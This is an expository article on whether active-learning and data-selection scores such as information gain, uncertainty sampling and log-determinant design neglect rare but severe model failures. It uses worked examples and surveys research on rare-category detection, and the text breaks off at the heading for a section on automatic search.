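# Does information-maximizing selection of training examples neglect rare but severe failures?

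## Selection scores, rarity and severity

In machine learning, data selection means choosing which examples to pay people to label or spend computing time training on. Raw examples (web pages, photographs, user prompts, source code) are usually plentiful, but labeling them takes people's time, and sometimes an expert's. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) mentions speech data in which marking the individual sounds takes 400 times as long as the recording. Many developers therefore give each candidate example a selection score, a number that estimates how much the model would learn from it, and then label or train on the examples that score highest.

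Some of the most important failures are rare but very harmful. A medical assistant that recommends a fatal dose once in a hundred thousand conversations is almost as accurate as one that never does. Whether scores designed to maximize learning neglect such failures depends on what the scores measure and what counts as neglect.

### The selection loop

Selection usually starts with a model that has already learned from a small labeled set, and with a pool, the set of unlabeled or unused examples from which a selection rule may choose. The budget is the number of examples that the developer can label or train on. In each round, a program uses the current model to compute a score for the examples in the pool and takes the best ones, up to the budget for that round. People label them. The developer adds them to the labeled set, retrains the model and computes fresh scores, because the retrained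 model makes different predictions. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write the selection step of round $s$ as

$$C_s = \arg\max_{C \subset P_{s-1},\ |C| \le c} S(M_{s-1}, C, D_{s-1})$$

where $P$ is the pool, $c$ the budget for the round, $M$ the current model, $D$ the data labeled so far and $S$ the score. So the score depends on the model, the candidates and the past data. The cost of a mistake is not among its inputs unless somebody puts it there.

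In a typical use, *Smart Cuts* (Lan, Menzies and Xu, 2025) applies the loop to models that detect insecure code, where security experts have to provide the labels. One of its datasets, Big-Vul, holds about 188,600 functions, of which about 10,900 are vulnerable. A random draw of 1,000 functions would contain about 58 vulnerable ones, so the experts would spend most of their time labeling harmless code.

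The same loop can be used when the labels already exist and computing time is scarce. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, call this active sampling and use active learning for the case where labels are missing. The score can use an example's true label in active sampling, but in active learning it has to average over the labels the example might have. For language models, an "example" may be a prompt, a text for fine-tuning, or a pair of responses for a person to compare.

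### Information gain and the three scores

The entropy of a probability distribution, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08. A Bayesian model carries a probability distribution over its own parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts), and each new label tends to narrow that distribution. The expected information gain of an example $x$ is the average drop in entropy that its label $y$ would bring:

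$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H[\theta \mid x, y]$$

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearrange this into a form that is much easier to compute:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H[y \mid x, \theta]$$

Here $H[y \mid x]$ is the model's overall uncertainty about the label, and the subtracted term is the average uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known. Suppose that, for some message, half of the plausible parameter settings predict "harmful" with certainty and the other half predict "harmless" with certainty. The label then has an entropy of 1 bit and the subtracted term is zero, so observing the label gives 1 bit of information about the parameters. If instead every setting predicts a 50% chance of "harmful", the entropy is still 1 bit, but the gain is zero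 because the label is equally random under every setting.

Uncertainty sampling keeps the overall uncertainty and drops the correction. It picks the example with the largest predictive entropy,

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x)$$

which, when there are only two possible labels, means the example whose predicted probability is nearest 0.5. This really does maximize information gain if the noise is the same for every example, since the dropped term is then a constant and the ranking doesn't change. Houlsby and colleagues point out that the condition suits some regression problems but not classification, where predictive entropy alone can't distinguish a model's ignorance from noise in the labels.

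Expected gradient length measures learning by how far an example would move the parameters. Training changes them along the gradient of the loss $\ell$, so a longer gradient means a larger update. Since nobody knows the label in advance, the score averages over the possible labels, using the model's own probabilities:

$$\mathrm{EGL}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x, y) \rVert$$

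Its link to information is looser. Kirsch and Gal show that the version with squared lengths is approximately an upper bound on twice the information gain, up to a constant. So when the approximation holds, a small score rules out a large gain, but a large score doesn't guarantee one.

Log-determinant selection, which statisticians call D-optimal design, scores a whole set of examples together. Represent each example by a feature vector $\varphi_i$, in practice often the input to a neural network's last layer. For a model with two possible labels, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of one of them, the information matrix of a set $C$ and its score are

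$$A(C) = \lambda I + \sum_{i \in C} p_i(1 - p_i)\, \varphi_i \varphi_i^\top, \qquad S(C) = \log\det A(C)$$

The small term $\lambda I$ represents prior knowledge and keeps the determinant above zero. Adding one more example raises the score by $\log\left(1 + p(1-p)\, \varphi^\top A^{-1} \varphi\right)$. This gain is large when the outcome is uncertain and $\varphi$ points in a direction that the chosen examples have not covered, so a near-copy of a chosen example adds little. Entropy and gradient length score each example separately, so near-copies can fill the top of the ranking.

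The remaining uncertainty can be pictured as an ellipsoid. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) applies the criterion to comparisons between language models and describes the aim as making the ellipsoid's volume small. If the distribution over the parameters is roughly Gaussian, its entropy is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det A$ plus a constant, so the set with the largest log-determinant leaves the least entropy and therefore gains the most information. *FisherSFT* (2025) uses a log-determinant to choose fine-tuning examples within a fixed budget, and its subtitle calls the criterion "information gain".

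Nothing in the formula for expected information gain reflects how often an input like $x$ will turn up in use. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, make this their main objection to it: an obscure input can score as high as a common one, or higher. They propose to measure how much the label of $x$ would reveal about the label $y_*$ of an input $x_*$ drawn from a stated target distribution $p_*$:

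$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p_*}\, I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one label reveals about the other. Settles describes a cruder fix, density weighting, which multiplies an example's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. Both repairs make sense for average accuracy, and both can work against a rare severe failure. If some type of input makes up a millionth of $p_*$, it gets a millionth of the weight in that average, whatever a mistake on it would cost.

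The formula also leaves out harm, by design. Houlsby and colleagues call information-theoretic selection "agnostic to the decision task at hand", which they consider an advantage when the loss function isn't known beforehand. David MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* had already derived three different selection criteria from three different specifications of what one wants to learn about. Sapsis (2019) shows in *Output-weighted optimal sampling for Bayesian regression and rare event statistics* that the usual criteria for regression can leave out even the output values already observed.

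### Three properties of a failure

How rare a failure is depends on the distribution of inputs, so a claim about rarity has to specify one. A failure can be rare in ordinary traffic but common in a pool that a developer built from attempted attacks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about automated red teaming, in which programs search for prompts that elicit bad behavior. The search finds severe failures but does not give their probability under a reference distribution of prompts.

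A failure can be rare because the input seldom arises or because the model seldom errs on a common input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) covers errors that occur in only a small share of the outputs for an input, however common that input is. Standard evaluations draw one or a few outputs per prompt, so they would usually miss an answer that the model gives one time in ten thousand. According to the paper, people query language models billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in ten million happens about a hundred times daily. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also start from the observation that rare but severe failures can become significant at deployment scale.

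Severity is how much harm a failure does when it happens, regardless of how often it happens. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a wrong date and an invented court ruling. A benchmark that reports an error rate counts each as one error, though their consequences differ by orders of magnitude. Some practical severity scales also include a probability. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades responses on four levels that combine the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm. This likelihood is the chance that a given response leads to harm, whereas rarity depends on how often the model produces such responses.

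A model's uncertainty about an input doesn't measure how severe a failure there would be. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) separates epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible noise. It identifies epistemic uncertainty with regret, the amount by which the model's error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. For a Bayesian model, the expected information gain at an input equals the expected regret there when error is measured by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. Log loss doesn't account for consequences, so if a filter gives the true label the same low probability for a joke and for a poisoning threat, the loss is the same.

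Rare inputs often have high uncertainty because the model has learned from few of them. When they do, the scores may well select them. But a model can also be confidently wrong. Suppose a filter gives a coded request for a poison a 0.1% probability of being harmful. The predictive entropy is close to zero. The label "harmful" would produce a large gradient, but expected gradient length multiplies it by 0.001, and the factor $p(1-p)$ also shrinks the example's contribution to the log-determinant. Full information gain has the same problem because it also computes its expectation from the model's probabilities. MacKay warns of a broader version of this problem. All three of his criteria assume that the hypothesis space (the set of explanations under consideration) is correct, which he says "may prove to be their main weakness".

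### Expected harm, average loss and tail loss

The expected harm of a failure is its frequency times its severity. For example, a model might have only two kinds of failure. It makes a formatting slip once in 100 uses, which does 1 unit of harm, and gives a dangerous instruction once in 100,000 uses, which does 10,000 units. Per use, the slip contributes 0.01 to expected harm and the dangerous instruction contributes 0.1. Dangerous instructions are therefore about 0.1% of failures but about 91% of expected harm, and eliminating them would raise accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points.

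Multiplying by severity only works if the severity numbers are proportional to harm, and on many scales they are not. Wang scores errors from 0.5 to 4. If those scores measured harm, the worst fabrication would be only eight times as bad as the slightest imprecision, yet the scale was motivated by differences of orders of magnitude. Any severity weight (a factor that raises an example's score or loss in proportion to harm) has the same problem, and someone has to decide how many wrong dates are as harmful as one invented ruling.

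Training usually minimizes the average loss over all cases. Tail loss measures only the worst cases; conditional value at risk, for instance, is the average loss over a chosen fraction of cases with the highest loss. Whether to focus on the tail and whether to account for severity are separate choices. Expected harm accounts for severity, but it is still an average over all cases. The tail of an ordinary loss contains the examples that the model predicts worst, and these may be mislabeled or garbled text that would hurt nobody.

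### Two senses of neglect

Saying that a selection score neglects rare severe failures can mean that it gives them fewer labels than random sampling would on average. If a fraction $q$ of the pool would expose the failure and the budget is $B$ labels, that average is $qB$.

It can also mean fewer labels than expected harm would justify. Let inputs of type $g$ arise with frequency $a_g$, let the model fail on them at a rate $r_g(n_g)$ after $n_g$ labels, and let each failure do harm $s_g$. Total expected harm is then

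$$\sum_g a_g\, r_g(n_g)\, s_g$$

If each label helps only with its own type, and each additional label helps less than the one before, the best split of the budget makes $-a_g\, s_g\, r_g'(n_g)$ equal for all types that receive some but not all of their available labels. The last label given to each of these types should therefore prevent the same amount of harm. A type with a large share of expected harm warrants more labels only if those labels would reduce its failures.

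The two standards can give different results. If 200 examples in a pool of a million would expose a severe failure, and the budget is 10,000 labels, random sampling would find two of the 200 on average. A score that finds 20 does ten times better, but 20 is still too few if labeling one more would prevent more harm than the least useful label used elsewhere. Conversely, if the model already handles all inputs of this type correctly, a score that selects none of the 200 does worse than random sampling by count, but labeling them would have prevented no harm. Comparing a score with random sampling requires only counts, while judging it by expected harm requires a severity for each failure and an estimate of how quickly labels would reduce that failure.

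## A small pool scored by each rule

This invented example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic short. A pool of 100,000 prompts has 90,000 in group A, 9,900 in group B and 100 in group C. Each group has one unknown number that a model must estimate, and labeling a prompt gives a noisy reading of its group's number. The harm on a prompt is the squared error of that estimate times a severity of 1 in A and B and 1,000 in C. The budget is 30 labels.

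Each group is its own feature direction, so a label from A carries no information about B or C. Each unknown number has a variance of 1 before any labels arrive, and the noise in a label also has a variance of 1. In a Gaussian model the reciprocals of these variances add up, so after $n$ labels a group's remaining variance is

$$v(n) = \frac{1}{1+n}$$

This is also the expected squared error of the estimate. The first label cuts it from 1 to 1/2, while the tenth cuts it only from 1/10 to 1/11.

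C makes up 0.1% of the prompts but accounts for half of the expected harm at the start. It contributes $0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1$, while A and B together contribute 0.999.

### Four ways to spend 30 labels

Random sampling draws from each group in proportion to its size, so on average A gets 27 labels, B gets 3 and C gets 0.03. About 97% of random samples contain no prompt from C.

Log-determinant selection maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. Because the directions are separate, the matrix is diagonal and the score is a sum:

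$$\log(1+n_A) + \log(1+n_B) + \log(1+n_C)$$

One more label in a group that already has $n$ raises the score by $\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{1+n}\right)$. The gain is 0.693 for a group's first label, 0.405 for its second, 0.095 for its tenth and 0.087 for its eleventh. It doesn't depend on the group's size or severity, so the best next label always comes from the group with the fewest labels so far, and the 30 labels end up split 10, 10 and 10. The determinant is then $11 \times 11 \times 11 = 1{,}331$, compared with $28 \times 4 \times 1 = 112$ for a random draw of 27, 3 and 0. Every group is left with a variance of 1/11, which is also the smallest worst-case variance possible with 30 labels here, a special case of a general theorem about such designs.

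*IRDS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same greedy step to choose mathematics problems for training language models. Because each further example adds less to the score, always taking the best next one reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. In the three-group pool, this method finds the best split exactly. Uncertainty sampling would find the same split if the model updated after every label, because the noise is equal in every group and the least-labeled group is always the most uncertain.

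A developer who cares about average error would weight each group's variance by its frequency $f$ and minimize

$$\frac{0.9}{1+n_A} + \frac{0.099}{1+n_B} + \frac{0.001}{1+n_C}$$

The next label in a group with $n$ labels lowers this sum by

$$\frac{f}{(1+n)(2+n)}$$

The best split is 23 labels in A, 7 in B and none in C. The 23rd label in A lowers the sum by 0.0016 and the seventh in B by 0.0018, but the first label in C would lower it by only 0.0005. C would not get a label until the 55th. Sapsis derives a sum of the same form for linear regression, with the typical squared size of the inputs along a direction in place of $f$. That sum doesn't depend on the outputs, so the rule keeps sampling any direction along which the inputs vary, even if it has no effect on the output.

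The fourth rule weights each variance by frequency times severity. Only C's weight changes, from 0.001 to 1, and the best split becomes 13 labels for A, 4 for B and 13 for C. With this split, the last label in each group lowers expected harm by about the same amount (0.0049 in A, 0.0050 in B and 0.0055 in C). The best additional label, a fourteenth for C, would lower it by 0.0048.

| Rule | A | B | C | Average squared error | Expected harm |
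|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.999 |
| Random sampling (typical draw) | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0.058 | 1.057 |
| Log-determinant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| Frequency-weighted variance | 23 | 7 | 0 | 0.051 | 1.050 |
| Frequency times severity | 13 | 4 | 13 | 0.084 | 0.156 |

The rule with the lowest average error does not reduce the harm from C at all. Log-determinant selection has the highest average error of the four rules, but its expected harm is only 17% above the minimum. It gives C more than 300 times as many labels as random sampling does.

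Log-determinant selection uses no information about harm, so its good result here depends on the numbers in the example. If the harm from an error in C were 100,000, the harm-weighted rule would put 28 labels in C and 2 in A, while log-determinant selection would still put 10 in each group. If the harm were 1, the ten labels in C would be nearly worthless.

Bickford Smith and colleagues draw the same contrast between information about parameters, which gives 10, 10, 10 here, and information about predictions, which gives 23, 7, 0. Their predictive score gives the latter result when the pool is its target distribution and labels are taken one at a time. They report that selecting for parameter information made accuracy fall as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs for the rule to pick. They also construct a limiting case in which the labels bring unlimited information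 about the parameters and none about the inputs of interest.

Obscure inputs are also a problem for C, because they compete with it for labels. Suppose the pool had 300 directions instead of three, nearly all of them harmless. Every untouched direction has the same first gain of 0.693, so the 30 labels go to 30 different directions. If ties are broken at random, C has a 10% probability of getting one label. That is better than random sampling's 3%, but far worse than getting ten labels.

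### When C looks like A

Now let C's prompts have exactly the same features as A's, and leave everything else alone. This could happen if C consisted of coded requests for a poison that a model represents just like ordinary chemistry homework. Log-determinant selection then has two directions to cover and gives each 15 labels. The direction that A and C share contains 90,100 prompts, and nothing in the score separates the 100 that matter from the rest. C can expect

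$$15 \times \frac{100}{90{,}100} \approx 0.02$$

labels. Random sampling gives it 0.03, so coverage now does worse than chance, because half of its budget goes to B.

Labels from A can make the model's estimate for C worse while making the model more confident in it, so the model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal the error. After 15 labels from A, the variance along the shared direction is 1/16, or about 0.06, and the model applies that figure to C too. If C's true number is unrelated to A's, the expected squared error on C is about 1.94, compared with 1 before any labels.

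Weighting the direction by severity doesn't help much either. The shared direction would get a weight of 1.9 and the split would become 25 and 5, but the 25 labels would still fall almost entirely on A, and the expected number from C would be only 0.03. The rule needs a way to identify the prompts in C, not just the direction they share with A. If a model has only one number for both groups, even labels from C can't make that number right for both.

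Neural networks can produce this kind of overlap. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes it in deep kernel learning, where a network computes features and a Gaussian process (a model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction) makes predictions from them. An unconstrained network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, and the Gaussian process then assigns low uncertainty to both. According to the paper, the usual training objective directly encourages this overlap.

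*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) also provides evidence for the favorable case, using a classifier that sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant. Some of the benign images contain a brightly colored patch, and these form a separate region in the network's feature space even though the labels don't record the patches. Clustering the features recovers such hidden groups well enough to help estimate performance on the worst group. On average, performance on the worst cluster differed from performance on the worst true group by less than half as much as overall performance did. A coverage rule working in that feature space would have a direction to find that distinguishes the images with patches.

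Whether a dangerous group separates like this probably depends on how visible its distinguishing features are. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) lists subtle visual features and unequal group sizes among the conditions under which a model performs differently on a subgroup than it does overall. In one experiment a model did far worse on patients without a chest drain than its overall results suggested. A drain is a tube fitted as treatment, so a model can learn to recognize the tube instead of the disease. The clinically important patients are those who don't have a drain yet.

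Selection experiments support this. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, found that choosing examples with diverse features in a network's second-to-last layer worked well only when the architecture suited the data or the data were easy to learn. On harder images, with a network not built for images, this method often did worse than random selection. They conclude that the features were not meaningful there, so spreading labels across them achieved little.

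A developer can also merge groups by hand. Li and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, most of which respond to only a small share of the problems. They group these features into 256 clusters because single features are too fine-grained to describe a whole collection. The clusters correspond to topics such as coordinate geometry, which makes the selection easy to audit, and the method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. But a rare kind of problem keeps its own direction only if the clustering separates it from more common kinds.

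### Expected gradient length for a yes-or-no label

So far every label has had the same amount of noise, but the noise varies when a label has two values, such as "failure" and "no failure". If the predicted probability of failure is near 0 or 1, observing the label resolves little uncertainty on average.

Logistic regression shows the effect in closed form. The model computes the probability of failure for a prompt with features $x$ as $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The gradient of the log loss with respect to $\theta$ is

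$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \begin{cases} -(1-p)\,x & \text{if the label is "failure"} \\ p\,x & \text{if the label is "no failure"} \end{cases}$$

The lengths are therefore $(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$ and $p\lVert x\rVert$. The model thinks the labels have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, so the average length is

$$\mathrm{EGL}(x) = p\,(1-p)\lVert x\rVert + (1-p)\,p\,\lVert x\rVert = 2p(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$$

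*A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (Yang and Loog, 2016) gives the same expression and notes that it favors examples that are uncertain or have large feature values.

Of two prompts with features of length 1, one with $p = 0.5$ scores 0.5 and one with $p = 0.001$ scores 0.001998. If a failure does 1 unit of harm on the first prompt and 1,000 on the second, their expected harms under the model's own probabilities are 0.5 and 1. The second prompt has twice the expected harm but gets about 1/250 of the score. Predictive entropy gives a smaller gap, a factor of about 88, with 1 bit for the first prompt and 0.011 bits for the second.

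The information matrix for yes-or-no labels contains the same $p(1-p)$, which can undo the 10, 10 and 10 split even when the three groups have separate directions. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for every prompt in A and B and 0.001 for every prompt in C, and these probabilities stay fixed. The first label from A or B then adds $\log(1.25) = 0.223$ to the score, while the first from C adds $\log(1.000999)$, about 0.001. The 30 labels now split 15, 15 and 0, and A and B would each need nearly 1,000 labels before the rule selected one from C.

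A logistic model that starts with all its parameters at zero and has never seen anything like C predicts 0.5 there, and all of these scores would then rate C highly. To predict 0.001, it must have seen earlier labels from C, or C must share some feature with prompts it has already been trained on, such as a constant term that reflects how rare failures are overall. The model's confidence may well be justified if it comes from labels in C, but if it comes from other prompts, it could conceal a dangerous error.

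Yang and Loog built a two-dimensional dataset where early confidence does this kind of damage, with two large clusters in the middle and some smaller ones further out. Each run started with one labeled point per class. When those points came from the large clusters, the first boundary between the classes was badly wrong, and most methods kept choosing points near it and missed the small clusters. Over 1,000 repetitions, random sampling was more accurate than eight of the nine active-learning methods, including uncertainty sampling and expected gradient length. The exception was a method that also explores away from the points it has already labeled. The dataset was an artificial worst case, and uncertainty sampling had the best average result on 44 real datasets. But those comparisons measured accuracy, which would barely change if a model missed a very small cluster.

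### The gradient after the label is known

If the label for the prompt with $p = 0.001$ is "failure", the gradient has length 0.999, which is 500 times its expected length and about twice what the uncertain prompt produces under either label. If the label is "no failure", the length is 0.001.

When the predicted failure probability of 0.001 is accurate, the low score is a fair estimate of how far a label would move the parameters, because only one label in a thousand would reveal a failure and the rest would change almost nothing. The score is still a poor guide to harm. If 10% of such prompts are actually failures, the average gradient length is about 0.1, or about 50 times the score. The score is least accurate where the model is confidently wrong, and without labels nobody can tell those prompts from the ones the model gets right.

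Ash and colleagues use an even lower estimate. They compute the gradient as though the model's favored label were the true one, and prove that no other label gives a shorter gradient for the last layer of a standard classifier. They treat its length as a conservative estimate of an example's influence. For the prompt at 0.001, the length is 0.001, which is half the expected length and about a thousandth of the length if the prompt is a failure. The method then samples examples with long gradients that differ from each other, and they note that it is unlikely to repeatedly pick examples the model is confident about. Across 33 combinations of dataset, network and batch size, it generally matched or beat the six alternatives, again measured by accuracy. Li and colleagues add a gradient term that also ignores less likely answers, since they compute it from the model's most likely answer to each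 problem.

When labels already exist, a developer can use the actual gradient. *SPICE* (2026) selects instruction-and-response pairs for fine-tuning by maximizing

$$\log\det\left(I + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} g_i g_i^\top\right)$$

where $S$ is the selected set, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on the recorded response and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha = 1$ and features of length 1, a confident error would add 0.692 to an empty set and an evenly uncertain prompt 0.223. A confident correct prediction would add about a millionth.

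Because it uses the known label, the rule can pick out C even when C's features match A's. If the model predicts 0.001 for both groups and is right about A and wrong about C, the gradients lie along the same line, but C's are about 1,000 times longer, so the rule selects C's prompts first. But a harmless prompt with a wrong label would produce an equally long gradient, and the rule would rank it just as high.

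## When the pool holds almost no failures: sky surveys, web advertising and an injury filter

In the three-group pool, the dangerous group C made up 0.1% of the prompts, and log-determinant selection had a separate direction for it from the start. Real pools can be much harder to select from, because the class that matters may have a few dozen members among a million records, and the model may have no category for it. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2004, mostly with sky objects, web pages and stories. Several concluded that people should do more than label the examples selected by a score.

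### Sky surveys and boring anomalies

Pelleg and Moore, in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (2004), describe an astronomer sifting through a large set of sky images. Current theory explains 99.9% of the objects well. Of the rest, 99% are what they call "boring anomalies", such as sensor faults, passing satellites and spikes of light from the optics. In a survey of a million objects, that leaves 1,000 anomalies, of which ten deserve telescope time. A strangeness score can cut the list from a million to a thousand, but it can't separate the ten from the other 990. Pelleg and Moore leave that to the expert, who sorts a few objects into named classes. A program then refits its model to the data and proposes more objects.

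They show how the choice of objects can go wrong with an artificial dataset of 2,000 points in the shape of an X and 100 points in a circle. The program models the data as a mixture of two Gaussian clouds, and the expert labels 35 points per round. If every point had a label, one wide cloud would cover the X and the other would cover the circle. With no labels, the program fits one cloud to each arm of the X and treats the circle as part of one arm.

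Selecting the points with the lowest likelihood under this model picks the tips of the arms. The expert labels them as belonging to the X, and the refitted model hardly improves. The program would have to go through nearly all the outlying points before it reached the circle. Selecting the most ambiguous points, a form of uncertainty sampling, picks those that either cloud could have produced. The circle's points clearly belong to one cloud, so they have low entropy and stay near the bottom of the list. Merging the two lists doesn't help, because the circle isn't near the top of either.

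The circle does not stand out when compared with the whole dataset. The overall density at a point is the sum of the contributions of all the clouds, weighted by their size, and it can be fairly high even where the point fits its own cloud badly. Pelleg and Moore therefore make a separate list for each cloud, or component of the mixture, ranking the points that belong mainly to it from worst fit to best. The program takes points from the lists in turn. In the example, most of the points it selects lie along the arms, but two lie in the circle, and labels for those two are enough for a perfect classification in the next round. Pelleg and Moore offer no theoretical justification for the method beyond this intuition.

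Their experiments measured how many labels the expert had to give before seeing at least one member of every class. On simulated data with ten classes, each half as large as the one before, the interleaved lists needed at most five rounds of 50 labels. Ambiguity selection did worse than random sampling because it only picks points that could belong to several existing components, and such points rarely come from a class missing from the model. In a catalog of 1.4 million sky objects, about 250 labels were enough to reach a class of 24 objects, while random sampling would have needed about 58,000 on average. On one very noisy dataset, though, random sampling was the best long-term strategy.

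This measure counts a class as found after one example. That makes sense for an astronomer, who can generalize from a single object, but a classifier usually needs more examples.

### Oddities that a model cannot learn

Labels on odd examples can also be wasted because the model can't learn from them. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. The methods included uncertainty sampling, an approximation of expected information gain, and a rule that spreads labels across the feature space. None consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

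To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked how much probability it gave to the correct answer for each example. For 25 to 30% of the examples, that probability stayed low throughout training. All the examples in a random sample of these belonged to a few recognizable groups, which the researchers call collective outliers. Some questions required reading text in the picture, some required outside knowledge, and others had several right answers. The selection methods chose large numbers of collective outliers early on and selected easier examples only when few outliers were left. After the researchers removed half of the pool, mainly collective outliers, the same methods became up to two or three times as label-efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and removing a tenth helped less still.

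The earlier budget formula assigns few labels to such examples, however severe the failure, because more labels hardly reduce the failure rate. Exact information gain should discount them too, but only if the model's hypothesis space is correct, which is the assumption MacKay worried about.

Deleting the outliers is risky. If a model is confidently wrong about a dangerous input throughout training, the probability it assigns to the correct answer is also low and steady, so the same filter would probably delete that input. Karamcheti and colleagues use the deletion only as an analytical tool. Some of their outliers were unlearnable only because the models they tested couldn't read text in pictures.

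### Web advertising and human search

Advertisers don't want their ads to appear next to pornography or hate speech. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, describe classifiers they developed at a company that rates web pages for this purpose. Depending on the category, between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million is objectionable. At the lower rate, a person who labeled 10,000 random pages would have a 0.1% chance of seeing even one objectionable page.

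They compared random sampling, uncertainty sampling, a committee of models that favors the rare class, and what they call guided learning, where people go and look for examples of each class, for instance with a search engine. The classifier was a logistic regression on the text of the page. The six test sets were much less skewed than real web traffic:

| Test set | Other examples per rare one |
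|---|---|
| Web pages with adult content | 20 |
| Web pages about guns and explosives | 150 |
| Web directory, science pages | 200 |
| Web directory, news pages | 100 |
| Web directory, games pages | 100 |
| Newsgroup posts about science | 80 |

Guided learning performed best by a large margin. Uncertainty sampling generally beat random sampling, so by that standard it did not neglect the rare class, but its advantage disappeared as the rare class shrank. When Attenberg and Provost removed science pages until there were 10,000 other pages for each one, neither uncertainty sampling nor random sampling could reliably find a single science page in 10,000 draws.

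On the newsgroup posts, uncertainty sampling improved the classifier quickly at first, but then progress stopped for a long time. The classifier had confidently predicted "not science" for some groups of science posts, so uncertainty sampling didn't select them until it had used up the less certain posts. Even at the end, when the classifier looked very good overall, the predicted probability for some science posts had hardly changed since the beginning.

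In these experiments, a program simulated the search by drawing half of each batch at random from the rare class, using labels that already existed. Real searchers might do better if they found especially clear examples, or worse if they found only the kinds they could think of. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge the simulation as a major limitation. They also warn about keyword filters, which make objectionable pages less rare in the data but favor particular kinds. If the test data have passed through the same filter, testing won't reveal what is missing.

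Search also costs more, though perhaps not prohibitively. In practice, the company could get several hundred objectionable pages, each for about twice the price of labeling a page. On the newsgroup data, search and uncertainty sampling were equally good value when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labeling one. At that price, it worked best to search until improvement slowed and then switch to uncertainty sampling. Most research on active learning begins with a small labeled set that already contains rare examples, and Attenberg and Provost ask why one shouldn't keep using the process that produced it.

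### What one example is worth

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) gives a theoretical reason for searching. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and a model fails on a single unknown interval. A learner can choose any point and get a label saying whether the model fails there, and it must describe the failures with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. An interval slightly longer than $\varepsilon$ could lie in about $1/\varepsilon$ separate places, and each "no failure" label rules out only about one of them. So in the worst case the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels.

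If somebody supplies one point inside the interval, the learner can find each end by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it, which takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. Finding both ends takes about 20 labels instead of about 1,000 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and about 40 instead of a million when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million.

They extend this to failures on several separate intervals. Their search step asks a person for an input that every hypothesis still under consideration gets wrong, and the learner considers more complicated hypotheses only when the person finds one. For $k$ intervals, the method needs at most $k + \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ searches, and the number of labels grows polynomially in $k$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For five intervals and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, 15 searches are enough.

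The proof assumes that the searcher finds a counterexample whenever one exists, which is a strong assumption when nobody has imagined the failure yet. The $\varepsilon$ is also an ordinary error rate that doesn't weight errors by harm, so the guarantee still holds if the learner misses a whole interval shorter than $\varepsilon$. A developer who cares about severe failures would have to set $\varepsilon$ well below their frequency. That might be practical when the effort required grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but hardly when it grows with $1/\varepsilon$.

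Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues write in *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) that standard classifiers "cannot be uncertain about classes that they have never observed". Predictive entropy is computed over the classes on the model's list. If a class isn't on the list, the model divides all of the probability among the others and may well give nearly all of it to one of them.

### Searching automatically

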